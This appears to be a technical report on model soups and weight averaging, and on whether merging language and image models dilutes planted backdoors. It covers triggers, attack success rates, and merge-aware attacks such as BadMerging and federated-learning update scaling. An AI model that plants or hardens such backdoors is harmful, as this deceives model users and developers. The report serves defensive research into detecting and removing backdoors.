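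Wortsman and colleagues also averaged models trained on different tasks. They combined the base with six fine-tuned versions of it, one each for ImageNet, small photos of ten kinds of object, textures, food, scenes and cars. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with other categories that none of the six had trained on, the soup scored 6.4 points higher than the base alone. The result depended substantially on which of the six they included.

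### Larger models and smaller gains

The gains are smaller for models that are already very accurate. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-G, a much larger image classifier, 58 times. The greedy soup averaged 14 of these models and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 90.88%. The best single model scored 90.78%, so the soup classified about 80 more test images correctly, a gain of 0.16 percentage points.

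The 90.78% score came from the model that did best on the test pictures, which no developer could have picked in advance. The model that did best on the validation set scored 90.72%, and averaged 84.38% on the five variants, against 85.02% for the soup. The soup's advantage over this model was statistically significant on every test set except the one with objects in varied scenes. With BASIC-L, another large model, a greedy soup drawn from 20 versions scored 90.98% on ImageNet, against 90.83% for the version with the best validation score.

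An improvement of a fifth of a point is unlikely to matter to most users, but a developer who has already run the sweep can get it with almost no extra computation.

### Why a soup can match an ensemble

Ensembles usually beat their members because different models make partly different mistakes. If a soup behaves like the ensemble of its parents, it should usually beat them too. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference between the losses of a two-model soup and the corresponding ensemble:

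L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ [α(1 − α)/2] × (−C + β²V)

Here α is the share of one of the two models. C is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α, which measures the curvature of the loss along the line between the models. V measures how differently the two models score the possible answers, giving most weight to answers with a high probability under the soup. β rescales the scores so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy. A negative result means the soup has the lower loss.

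If the loss curve is bowl-shaped, C is positive and favours the soup. The term β²V can only favour the ensemble. It is small when the two models give similar scores or when the soup is confident. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the models' margins differ by 2, V is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1 when the soup gives each answer a probability of 50%, and about 0.04 when it gives one of them 99%. With equal shares and β = 1, this term adds 0.125 to the soup's loss in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

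The soup and the ensemble therefore have nearly the same loss when the loss is almost flat between the parents and the soup's predictions are confident. When the parents differ only in their last layer, the two losses are identical and C equals β²V.

Wortsman and colleagues checked the approximation on 21 pairs of models at 11 shares. It correlated strongly with the measured difference in loss once they excluded the highest of the three learning rates, 10⁻⁴. The derivation assumes that the scores change fairly smoothly along the line, which is less plausible when fine-tuning has moved the weights far.

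### The angle between updates, and high learning rates

Averaging two identical models gains nothing, so the models have to differ. Wortsman and colleagues measured how much two fine-tuned models differed by computing the angle between their task vectors, θ_1 − θ_base and θ_2 − θ_base. They compared this angle with the gain from averaging, which is the accuracy of the equal average minus the mean accuracy of the two models. Pairs at a wider angle tended to gain more. Changing the learning rate, the random seed or the distortion of training images produced wider angles.

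A simple bowl illustrates why. If the loss has constant curvature h along the line between two models at a distance d, then

L(midpoint) = [L(θ_1) + L(θ_2)]/2 − hd²/8

For two updates of length r at an angle φ, the squared distance between the fine-tuned models is d² = 2r²(1 − cos φ). Widening the angle from 60 to 90 degrees doubles d² and therefore the gain from averaging. As in the experiment, this gain is measured against the mean of the two models' losses. If one model is much worse than the other, the averaged model can have a lower loss than that mean but a higher loss than the better model.

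The low-error region also has to be wide enough to contain both models. With learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, Wortsman and colleagues found points between the fine-tuned models with lower error than either. When they fine-tuned one model at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the other at 3 × 10⁻⁵, the error rose on the line between them, so the distance between the models hurt their average. This is the main reason the uniform soup of 72 models fell short on ImageNet. The models trained at high rates were usually less accurate as well, so the greedy recipe left them out.

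Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found the same relation between angle and gain in a language model. In *Trajectory Soup*, they started several training runs from one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and varied settings such as the data order and learning rate. The more closely the main directions of two runs aligned, the less blending them tended to improve the score (a correlation of −0.80). They too warn that changing the settings too aggressively can make the merged model worse than the models it was made from.

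### Text classification and stated limits

In 2022 the evidence for language models was weaker than for image classifiers. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned each of five early language models (two sizes of BERT and three of T5) 32 times on each of four classification tasks. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 model-task combinations and tied in the other 10. For the middle-sized T5, the soup raised the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical from 58.8 to 60.2. It also raised accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another from 78.3% to 79.1%, or two more correct answers on a validation set of 277 questions.

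These scores come from the datasets' validation sets. If the same questions were also used to choose the models in the soup, a greedy soup could not have scored below the best single model, so the fact that it never did would be weak evidence for averaging.

The uniform soups did much worse. On the grammar task, the smaller BERT's best version scored 59.1 and its uniform soup scored 0, which is no better than guessing. The learning rates in this sweep ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, so some versions' weights were probably too far apart to average. Wortsman and colleagues describe the text experiments as preliminary.

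Soups gained less when the base model was pre-trained on a smaller, less varied dataset than CLIP's. They also didn't improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In a test with 20 CLIP models that differed only in their random seed, the ensemble was better calibrated than a single model, but the soup was not.

### Averaging in language-model training since 2025

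Averaging has since become a common step in training language models. Some laboratories average parallel runs from one starting point, as in a soup, and others average successive checkpoints from a single run.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, gives the clearest comparison for parallel runs. For each of six data mixes, the developers took a 7-billion-parameter model near the end of its pre-training and trained three copies on the same data in different orders. On a suite of multiple-choice tests, the average of the three copies beat the best single copy by 0.3 to 2.0 points. On 200 school mathematics questions, the average scored higher in four mixes and the same in one. In the remaining mix it scored 43.0%, against 60.5% for the best single copy, although the report states that averaging was always equal or better. The final 7B model is an average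 of three checkpoints, and the 13B and 32B models are averages of four.

*Limite 1B* (2026) uses a similar design. Its developers varied the data order and learning rate across three runs, and the uniform soup beat each run on a set of competition mathematics problems. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes fine-tuning at four learning rates in parallel, followed by about 12 hours of evaluation, merging and checking. This process is close to the original use of soups.

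The models still need a shared starting point. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that soups of separately pre-trained language models scored close to random guessing on standard tests, while soups made during continued pre-training slightly outperformed ensembles.

The largest experiments on averaging successive checkpoints come from ByteDance and are reported in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The team averaged checkpoints from a stage of pre-training with a constant learning rate. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion parameters and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around a good solution without settling, and their average lies nearer the middle. Developers normally bring the weights closer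 to the middle by annealing, which means gradually lowering the learning rate. Li and colleagues found that averaging could roughly match annealing but gained less once the learning rate was already very low. Averages of widely spaced checkpoints from early in training were worse than no averaging, because the weights were still changing too much.

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), which covers several types of network, also finds that averaging shortens training and works best when combined with annealing. *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses the uniform average as its standard baseline for pre-training. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the released A.X K2 base model is instead an average of the last six checkpoints that gives more weight to the later ones.

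Huang and colleagues combined both approaches on a model with 7.9 billion parameters. Averaging checkpoints from the best single run gave a mean score of 68.55 across their tests. Averaging the final checkpoints of three full-length runs gave 68.67, and averaging several good checkpoints from each of those runs gave 68.96, but both required three times as much training. With the same total training as the single run, their method scored 68.72. After identical instruction training, the first three models scored 61.11, 61.23 and 61.52 respectively, so a small advantage remained.

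*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares several ways of averaging late checkpoints. None was consistently better than the checkpoint the developers had already selected, so they kept that one.

Much of this averaging can't be expected to dilute a backdoor that comes from poisoned data. The three OLMo 2 copies in each comparison trained on the same documents, so each could learn the same backdoor, and the average would then keep it for the same reason it keeps a shared skill. Checkpoints saved after a single run has learned the backdoor would probably share it too. Huang and colleagues make the general point with their own bowl-shaped model of the loss, in which averaging N independent runs divides the errors specific to each run by N but leaves the errors they share.

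### What clean validation cannot detect

The soup experiments measured intended skills on ordinary test data. Wortsman and colleagues did not plant a behaviour in one parent and look for it in the soup. Their distribution-shifted images are unusual, but they contain no trigger to which only one parent responds, so we cannot infer a soup's attack success rate from its high accuracy on them.

The greedy recipe cannot reject a parent for having a backdoor, because it selects only by accuracy on inputs without the trigger. No soup experiment tested this, but it follows from how the recipe works. In the toy film-review classifier from the start of the report, the ten parents differ only in the weight for "cobalt teapot", which has no effect on reviews that lack the phrase. Every average of these parents therefore has the same accuracy on clean reviews, and because the greedy recipe accepts ties,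 it keeps all ten.

The bowl formula leads to the same conclusion. Clean loss has no curvature along the teapot weight, so changing that weight does not affect clean loss. The theory of soups explains how averaging works along directions that affect clean loss. Along other directions, the average simply follows from each model's share.

A greedy soup may still leave out a backdoored model for another reason, for example because the attacker damaged its ordinary accuracy or trained it at such a high learning rate that it no longer averages well with the others. The ViT-G soup left out some models trained with one variant of an optimisation method because adding them sharply lowered validation accuracy. A careful attacker would try to avoid both problems.

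Greedy selection can even give a backdoored parent a larger share than uniform averaging does. Each model's share is 0.014 in a uniform soup of 72 models, but 0.2 in the greedy soup of five. The most accurate model on the validation set always enters the soup, and if no other model passes the test, its share is 1. This may explain some of the ties in the text experiments. Whether the backdoor survives depends on its threshold. The toy's teapot bonus has no effect at a share of 0.2, but at 0.25, in a greedy soup of four models, it would make half the triggered reviews positive.

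Learned soups have the same weakness, since they set each model's share of the average by the loss on clean data. So does the method of Huang and colleagues, which ranks checkpoints by validation loss. A validation set taken from poisoned training data would be worse. If 1% of its pictures carried the trigger and the attacker's label, a backdoored model could gain up to one percentage point of validation accuracy by giving that label, which is more than the greedy CLIP soup gained on ImageNet.

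Adding triggered inputs to the validation set would expose the backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't make them. Researchers who plant the backdoor themselves know the trigger, and *Here's a Free Lunch* uses triggered inputs to measure how much of the backdoor remains after a merge.

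## Averaging backdoored language models with other models

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Ansh Arora, Xuanli He and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and averaged those models with others.

Their main experiment, from 2024, uses BERT-base, which is far smaller than current language models. They fine-tuned it on SST-2, about 67,000 short texts from film reviews, to label each text positive or negative. To make a backdoored version, they put a trigger into 20% of the training texts and labelled them "negative". The ASR is the percentage of positive test reviews that the model labels negative when the trigger is present.

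They made five backdoored models, each with its own kind of trigger:

- rare strings such as "cf" or "mn" at random places in the text
- the inserted sentence "I watched this movie"
- a fixed sentence structure, which a paraphrasing program imposes on the review
- synonyms, which a trained program substitutes for some of the original words
- a set of ordinary words that the attacker has made unusually common in negative examples

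Each merged model is an equal average of its source models. The table gives the ASR in per cent, and the fractions show how much of the average comes from the model with the backdoor in question.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | With one clean model (1/2) | With the four other backdoored models (1/5) | With all of these (1/6) | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
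| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Ordinary words | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Averaging with one clean model was a poor defence. Every backdoor still worked on at least a third of the test reviews, and two worked on about 60% or more. Averaging all six models was a much better defence, and against the inserted-sentence backdoor the result was practically as safe as the clean model.

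After averaging, the ordinary-words backdoor has an ASR of 47.5%, which is only 6.1 points above a clean model's 41.4% on the same inputs. The clean model's rate may be this high because the trigger rewrites the review so heavily that its meaning can change. In one example, a film that is brilliant "when it hits its mark" becomes one that feels special "even after it misses its mark", which a clean classifier might well call negative. After subtracting the clean model's rate, the six-model average removed between 85% and nearly all of the ASR that each backdoor had added. The largest remaining increase was 10.5 points, for the synonym trigger.

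The merged models still labelled about 93% of ordinary test reviews correctly, slightly more than the backdoored models did on their own. The amount of poisoned data made little difference to the effect of averaging. With 1% of the training texts poisoned instead of 20%, averaging lowered the synonym backdoor's ASR from 81.2% to 26.8%.

### Why differently backdoored models clean one another

In the table's one column without a clean model, averaging five backdoored models surprisingly removed most of each backdoor.

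A model that has learned to react to "cf" has not learned to react to "I watched this movie", so on a review with that sentence it behaves much like a clean model and favours the correct label. For any one trigger, therefore, four of the five parent models favour the correct label. Arora and colleagues similarly explain the result by saying that each backdoor pattern is in the minority when many models are merged.

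The survival threshold from the blends with a base model gives a rough idea of the numbers. Suppose the backdoored parent favours the wrong label by a margin of m1 on some triggered review, and the other parents favour the right label by m0 on average. If margins change in a straight line with the weights, the merged model's margin for the wrong label is

αm1 − (1 − α)m0

where α is the backdoored parent's share. This is above zero when α is greater than m0/(m0 + m1). With invented margins of m1 = 8 and m0 = 4, the threshold is one third. At a share of one half the merged margin is +2 and the backdoor works, while at one fifth it is −1.6 and the review gets its correct label.

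The formula is the same as before, except that the other parent models replace the base model. Because they have learned the task, their margins also work against the backdoor.

Arora and colleagues conclude that merging the backdoored models with each other is more effective than merging one of them with a clean model. But each backdoored model's share of the average also fell from one half to one fifth, which could account for the difference. Another of their tests allows a closer comparison. The backdoored model had a share of one quarter, and the other three parents were clean models trained on other reviews. The mean ASR over the five triggers was 25.6%, compared with 25.5% for four backdoored partners and a share of one fifth, so a parent with a different backdoor seems about as useful as a clean one.

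This makes averaging practical for a user who has several models and doesn't know which to trust. Anyone who already has a model that does the same job and that they know is clean could just use that model.

Averaging stops helping if several parents have the same backdoor. With the margins above, two such parents out of five would have a joint share of 0.4, over the threshold. Arora and colleagues gave all five models the same target label but five different triggers, so their experiment doesn't cover this case.

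### What the other parents were trained on

How much a backdoor fades depends heavily on which clean model goes into the average, not only on the backdoored model's share. Arora and colleagues trained clean BERT models on film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and product reviews from Amazon, then averaged them in every combination with each backdoored SST-2 model. The first row of the table repeats the earlier result for a clean SST-2 model.

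| Clean parents | Backdoored model's share | ASR, rare strings | ASR, inserted sentence | Mean ASR, all five triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1/2 | 59.3 | 34.7 | 51.3 |
| IMDB | 1/2 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 87.4 |
| Yelp | 1/2 | 84.8 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| Amazon | 1/2 | 78.0 | 23.9 | 55.7 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 1/3 | 53.8 | 30.5 | 48.6 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 1/3 | 45.8 | 10.5 | 37.7 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 1/3 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 30.9 |
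| All three | 1/4 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 25.6 |

At the same share of one half, the rare-string backdoor's ASR ranged from 59.3% to 99.5%, depending on the clean model. The IMDB model had almost no effect on it, although IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews. The Amazon model suppressed the inserted-sentence backdoor better than a clean model trained on the backdoored model's own dataset. All these merged models labelled at least 90% of ordinary reviews correctly, including those that kept most of the backdoor.

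The survival threshold may explain this. In a merge of two models, the backdoor appears whenever m1 is larger than m0, and the IMDB model may have favoured the correct label only weakly on these inputs. IMDB reviews are much longer than the snippets in SST-2, so a model trained on them could well be less certain about a single sentence. This is only an interpretation, because the experiment recorded the models' answers and not their margins.

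The same reading explains how three clean models can together suppress a backdoor that none of them suppresses alone. With equal shares, the backdoor appears only if m1 is larger than the sum of the clean models' margins. Say m1 is 8 and the clean models' margins are 2 for IMDB, 5 for Yelp and 7 for Amazon. The backdoor then appears when the backdoored model is averaged with any one of them. It also appears with IMDB and Yelp together, since 8 is more than 2 + 5, but not with either of the other pairs or with all three. These margins are invented, but they put the single models and the pairs in the same order as the measured rates for rare strings.

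Users who download models often can't find out how they were trained. To imitate this, Arora and colleagues took eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, some apparently trained on tweets and one on poems, and averaged each of the 28 possible pairs with a backdoored SST-2 model. The attack success rate fell significantly for these combinations.

The merging method mattered less than the choice of parents. When all six parents came from SST-2, the mean ASR was 23.1% for the plain average, 22.8% for TIES, and 23.5% for Fisher merging, which weights each parameter by its estimated importance in each model. TIES did worse than the plain average when the clean parents came from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. This may be because TIES can preserve changes that only one parent made, but then a similar gap should appear among the SST-2 models.

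### Longer training makes a backdoor harder to dilute

Arora and colleagues also trained clean and backdoored models for 3, 6 and 9 epochs (full passes through the training data) and averaged them in pairs. The defence was weaker when the backdoored model had trained for longer than the clean one. With 9 epochs for the backdoored model and 3 for the clean model, the ASR was still 67.3%, significantly higher than for the other combinations.

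Margins may again explain this, since six extra epochs would probably raise m1 and leave m0 unchanged. The backdoored model's ASR on its own was already close to 100%, so it could hardly show the change.

Merges of six models were much less sensitive to training length. Arora and colleagues sampled 200 of the 729 possible combinations of training lengths, and the ASRs stayed close to the clean model's. They conclude that the defence works regardless of training length, but their result for pairs contradicts this as a general claim. The 200 merges support the narrower claim that the defence tolerates considerable variation in training length when each model has a one-sixth share. At that share, the backdoored parent's margin would have to be more than five times the others' average to prevail.

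### Offensive posts, news and questions

The six-model average gave quite different results on three other classification tasks. OLID contains social-media posts, and the backdoor makes the model call offensive ones harmless. AG News has four categories of news story, and the attacker's label is "Sports". In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The figures are mean ASRs, in per cent, over the five kinds of trigger.

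| Dataset | Backdoored models alone | Six-model average | Clean model alone | Excess over the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 4.7 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 | 8.1 |
| AG News | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 11.1 |

On OLID, the merged model still labels half of the triggered offensive posts as inoffensive, but most of these errors have nothing to do with the backdoor. A clean model mislabels a third of the offensive posts even when the trigger is only a few rare strings, so it must be bad at recognising them, which averaging can't fix. Some of the backdoor did remain, though, because the merged model's ASR with the inserted sentence was 55.3%, against 39.3% for the clean model.

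QNLI had the worst result relative to the clean model, with the inserted sentence and the synonyms each remaining more than 17 points above it. OLID and QNLI also have by far the smallest training sets of the four datasets, with roughly 12,000 and 10,000 examples against 67,000 and 108,000 for the other two. Fewer examples mean fewer training steps, which might leave the other parent models with weaker margins for the correct answer, but four datasets are too few to establish this.

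One competing defence, which is designed to detect triggered inputs from the model's internal activity, did better than averaging on both datasets, with a mean ASR of 27.2% on OLID and 3.2% on QNLI. But using it requires knowing exactly how many of the inputs are poisoned, which a real user would not know.

### Models that follow instructions

Arora and colleagues ran three further tests on instruction-following models, which, unlike classifiers, have to do more than pick a label. They took models that other researchers had backdoored and averaged each with a clean model.

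In one of these models, a trigger phrase biased judgements towards positive answers. Averaging lowered its ASR from 92% to 18%, against 15% for a clean model. Another model, from a 2023 contest on detecting hidden backdoors, wrote a particular harmful text when given certain trigger phrases. Averaging lowered its ASR from 98.5% to 2.0%, and the clean model never produced the text. The result was the same when the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, so the harmful text was no longer even a likely second choice. The third model had learned to mention McDonald's in its answers, and averaging reduced how often it did so from 3.4% to 0.2%, but this is a weak test because the starting rate was so low.

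For the contest model, Arora and colleagues also measured accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Clean model | Backdoored model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 56.4 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 72.5 | 67.4 | 70.4 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 61.8 | 50.0 | 55.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 57.0 | 45.3 | 53.0 |

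A user who started with the backdoored model gains up to 7.7 points from averaging, while one who started with the clean model loses up to 6.3.

Halving the update left all the benchmark scores near the midpoint between the two parent models but almost eliminated the backdoor. The harmful text may have been fragile because it could fail at any token, while each benchmark score combines thousands of separate questions with different thresholds.

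### Tests on larger language models since 2025

*Here's a Free Lunch* includes two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Mistral, fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, which the developer can later add to the originals. In the six-model average on SST-2, the ASR for rare strings was 7.0% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Mistral, slightly lower than for BERT. For synonyms, it was 20.7% for both models. Three studies from 2025 tested merging as a defence against ordinary backdoors in models of about this size, and all three found that it worked well.

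Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, studied language models that grade the answers of other models. They trained a version of Mistral-7B to give marks from 1 to 5, with a backdoor that awards a 5 whenever the answer contains "cf". On triggered answers to 80 prompts, the backdoored judge gave top marks 93.8% of the time. They then averaged its weights equally with those of a second poisoned judge, which compares two answers and picks the better one. The merged judge never gave a triggered answer top marks, and its mean mark fell from 4.9 to 1.6, close to a clean judge's 1.5. Its agreement with an outside judge on ordinary answers rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. Further fine-tuning on clean data was almost as effective against the backdoor, with an attack success rate of 6.25%, but it requires clean data and another training run.

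This result is less obvious than the one for the five BERT models, because both judges had learned to react to "cf". But one responded by giving a high mark and the other by preferring one of two answers, which may be why the backdoors didn't reinforce each other. Tong and colleagues attribute the result to the small merging coefficient and treat one half as small enough to dilute a backdoor, but the BERT results show that it often isn't.

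Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, used parents trained on unrelated tasks. They gave Llama-3-8B an ordinary rare-word backdoor while training it to recognise paraphrases, then merged it with two clean models, one trained on QNLI and the other on detecting hate speech. The ASR fell from 100% to 0% on all three tasks with each of four merging methods. So merging can remove a backdoor even when the clean parents don't share the backdoored model's task. This backdoor may have been easy to remove because training used only 500 examples per task and the backdoor's output was a fixed word that a clean model would be very unlikely to write.

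The merged model did worse than a merge of three clean models on the backdoored parent's own task, recognising paraphrases with 68.2% accuracy against 77.8%. On the other two tasks it scored within a point of the clean merge.

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests the widest set of attacks. It considers a customer who pays an untrusted company to fine-tune a model but keeps a tenth of the training data. The customer fine-tunes a clean model on this data with LoRA, then merges it with the company's model. The full defence also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt, but the results given here are for merging alone. The experiments used GPT2-XL, Llama-2-7B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with five attacks on SST-2, including three that edit the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. Merging reduced the ASRs from between 56.7% and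 100% to between 0% and 9.1%.

Merging also made the Llama-2 model more accurate on ordinary reviews for all five attacks. Direct editing had reduced its accuracy to about 70%, and merging with the clean parent recovered some of that loss. The largest drop in accuracy in any of the 15 merges was 4.3 points.

Chen and colleagues merged with SLERP, which should differ little from a plain average when the two parents are this similar. In a separate comparison on Llama-2, with the definitions included, linear averaging and SLERP had the same overall score, and TIES scored lower. In one TIES merge, accuracy on a six-way emotion task fell to 52.6% while the ASR stayed at 22.5%. Chen and colleagues' defence also improved as they gave the clean model more data, which fits the idea that a clean parent needs strong margins.

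Merging was slightly less effective on chat models that had learned to help with harmful requests. On its own, it brought the ASR below 10% in most cases. In one example, a merged model refused to say how to buy cocaine but still listed the cars that are easiest to steal.

### Attackers who expect the merge

In all four studies, averaging removed a large part of an ordinary backdoor, and the later studies cover larger models, edited weights and parents with different tasks. Most of the evidence still comes from models that choose among a few labels or give a short answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs parents with identical architectures and the same kind of output. Chen and colleagues object that several such models may be hard to find, so the customer in their setup trains one.

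A more serious limitation is that the attackers in *Here's a Free Lunch* did not know anyone would average their models, so they had no reason to make a backdoor stronger than the released model required.

Chen and colleagues tested one attacker who expected a merge and tried to cancel the clean parent's contribution in advance. Their full defence, including the definitions, still held the ASR to between 8.6% and 15.3% on five models. But a backdoor that Yuan and colleagues designed for merging kept an ASR of 100% in the same three-model merge that reduced the ordinary backdoor's ASR to 0%. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that stays dormant in the poisoned parent and becomes active only after a merge.

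## Backdoors when each parent contributes only a small share

In an equal merge of ten models, each fine-tuning update shrinks to a tenth of its size. An attacker can compensate by submitting a larger update or choosing a trigger that works even with a small one. The first method comes from federated learning, in which many participants train copies of one model on their own data and a server repeatedly averages their updates into a shared model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that an ordinary backdoored update had little lasting effect, because averaging cancelled most of it and the rest soon faded from the shared model. But making an update a hundred times as large offsets a share of one hundredth. After one such enlarged update, the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while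 its ordinary accuracy did not suffer.

The standard defence is to limit the length of each update. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a model that reads handwritten digits, with one attacker among the 30 participants in every round. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not. In most rounds, nine-tenths of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit had to be fairly close to the normal range. Attackers can also stay within a limit. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined limits with random noise, the attack still worked with 5% of a round's participants malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) reports attacks that stayed within carefully chosen limits and passed every defence it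 considers. It also suggests that an attacker can build up a backdoor slowly over several rounds.

A merge of published models usually happens only once, so an attacker cannot build up a backdoor gradually. Multiplying an update by a hundred would probably ruin the parent's ordinary accuracy, which users can test before merging. A backdoor aimed at such a merge therefore has to fit into an update of fairly normal size.

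### Ordinary backdoors at a coefficient of 0.3

In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues merged six CLIP image classifiers, each fine-tuned for a different task. Only one parent had a backdoor. It recognised the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photos of animals and objects. The other five recognised cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The backdoor made the CIFAR-100 parent label any picture with a patch covering 1% of its area as "aquarium fish". Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew neither the other parents nor the merging method.

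The experiment covered five merging methods. Task arithmetic and TIES used a coefficient of 0.3. RegMean combines each layer's weights so that its outputs stay close to the parents' outputs. AdaMerging uses unlabelled images to choose a separate coefficient for each parent and layer, and Surgery adds a small correction module to the result of AdaMerging. The table gives the ASR in per cent for four existing kinds of backdoor.

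| Backdoor | Parent alone | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Label-consistent | 89.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| TrojanNN | 100 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 28.3 | 16.0 |

*BadMerging* states in its introduction that all attack success rates are below 20% after merging. This holds for 37 of the 40 results in the main comparison, which repeats the experiment with a second task for the backdoored parent. The three exceptions come from Dynamic Backdoor, which adjusts the trigger during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a trigger may have some effect even on a model without the backdoor.

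Merges of clean parents gave the attacker's label at most 0.4% of the time, so even an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% means that a little of the backdoor survived. When all the parents had the same task and each contributed a 1/k share, the ASRs of the existing backdoors quickly dropped to zero as k increased.

### How the features change with the coefficient

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the model chooses the caption whose list is most similar. Fine-tuning didn't change the caption encoder, so a triggered picture could get a different label only if its features changed. Zhang and colleagues plotted these features while varying the backdoored parent's coefficient and keeping the other five parents in the merge.

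At a coefficient of 1, the features of the triggered pictures formed a compact cluster, and the model gave all the pictures the attacker's label. As the coefficient fell, the features moved out of the cluster along roughly straight paths. At 0, they were spread out according to what the pictures showed. For example, the features of a camel photo with the patch would start among those of aquarium fish and end near those of other camels.

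The backdoor worked at a coefficient of 1 with the other parents in the merge, so their presence alone did not cancel it. In the BERT experiments, the clean parents had learned the same task as the backdoored parent and favoured the correct answer. Here they had learned other tasks, and the merged model probably favoured the correct label mostly because of the base model, which could already recognise many of the pictures.

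Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, build on a more general form of this pattern. Let f(θ) be the features that a model with weights θ produces for some picture. For two models fine-tuned from the same base,

f(αθ_1 + (1 − α)θ_2) ≈ αf(θ_1) + (1 − α)f(θ_2)

Averaging the weights thus gives roughly the average of the features. Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error:

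error ≤ α(1 − α)Hd²/2

Here d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and H is an upper limit on how sharply the features curve along the line between them. The limit on the approximation's error is highest at equal shares, and it quadruples when the distance doubles. The approximation is therefore most reliable when the models' weights are still close together after fine-tuning.

CLIP's similarity scores are weighted sums of the features, apart from a scaling that affects every label equally. If the features move in a straight line, the margins also change in equal steps, as the estimate of the survival threshold assumes.

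### Triggers that already act on the base

An ordinary backdoor has to move a picture's features all the way from its real content to the attacker's label. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack for merging whose trigger already pushes the unmodified base model towards that label. The trigger then pushes both the base and the backdoored model towards the label, so it usually does the same to blends of the two.

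With the invented margins from earlier, −4 and +8 at the two ends, an ordinary backdoor has a margin of −0.4 at a coefficient of 0.3, so the picture gets its correct label. If the trigger produces a margin of +1 even without the backdoored weights, the margin at 0.3 is +3.1, and there is no survival threshold because the margin is positive at every coefficient from 0 to 1.

The next table compares the ASR (%) of the full attack with that of the same type of trigger on a merge whose CIFAR-100 parent had no working backdoor. The comparison is meant to separate the effect of the trigger from that of the backdoored parent.

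| CIFAR-100 parent | Parent alone | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a working backdoor | 0.5 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 42.2 | 23.2 | 11.5 |
| Backdoored | 100 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

The full attack succeeded almost every time with all five merging methods. The backdoored parent added 80 percentage points to the success rate under task arithmetic but only 47 under TIES, where the trigger alone already worked much better. Zhang and colleagues explain that TIES and RegMean produce merged models closer to the base model, for which the attacker chose the trigger.

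With task arithmetic, the trigger alone had an attack success rate of 96.4% on a merge of the other five parents, with no CIFAR-100 parent. Adding a CIFAR-100 parent without a backdoor lowered the rate to 18.2%, while adding the backdoored one raised it to 98.1%. So in this setting the attacker's parent mainly had to avoid the resistance that normal training on CIFAR-100 would have provided, and hardly had to strengthen the trigger.

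The attack in *BadMerging* therefore combines a backdoor with an adversarial example, which is an input altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish the two. An adversarial example exploits the boundaries a model already has between categories, whereas a backdoor shifts those boundaries. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) cites earlier work on inherent triggers, which are weaknesses in pre-trained models that act like backdoors although nobody planted them.

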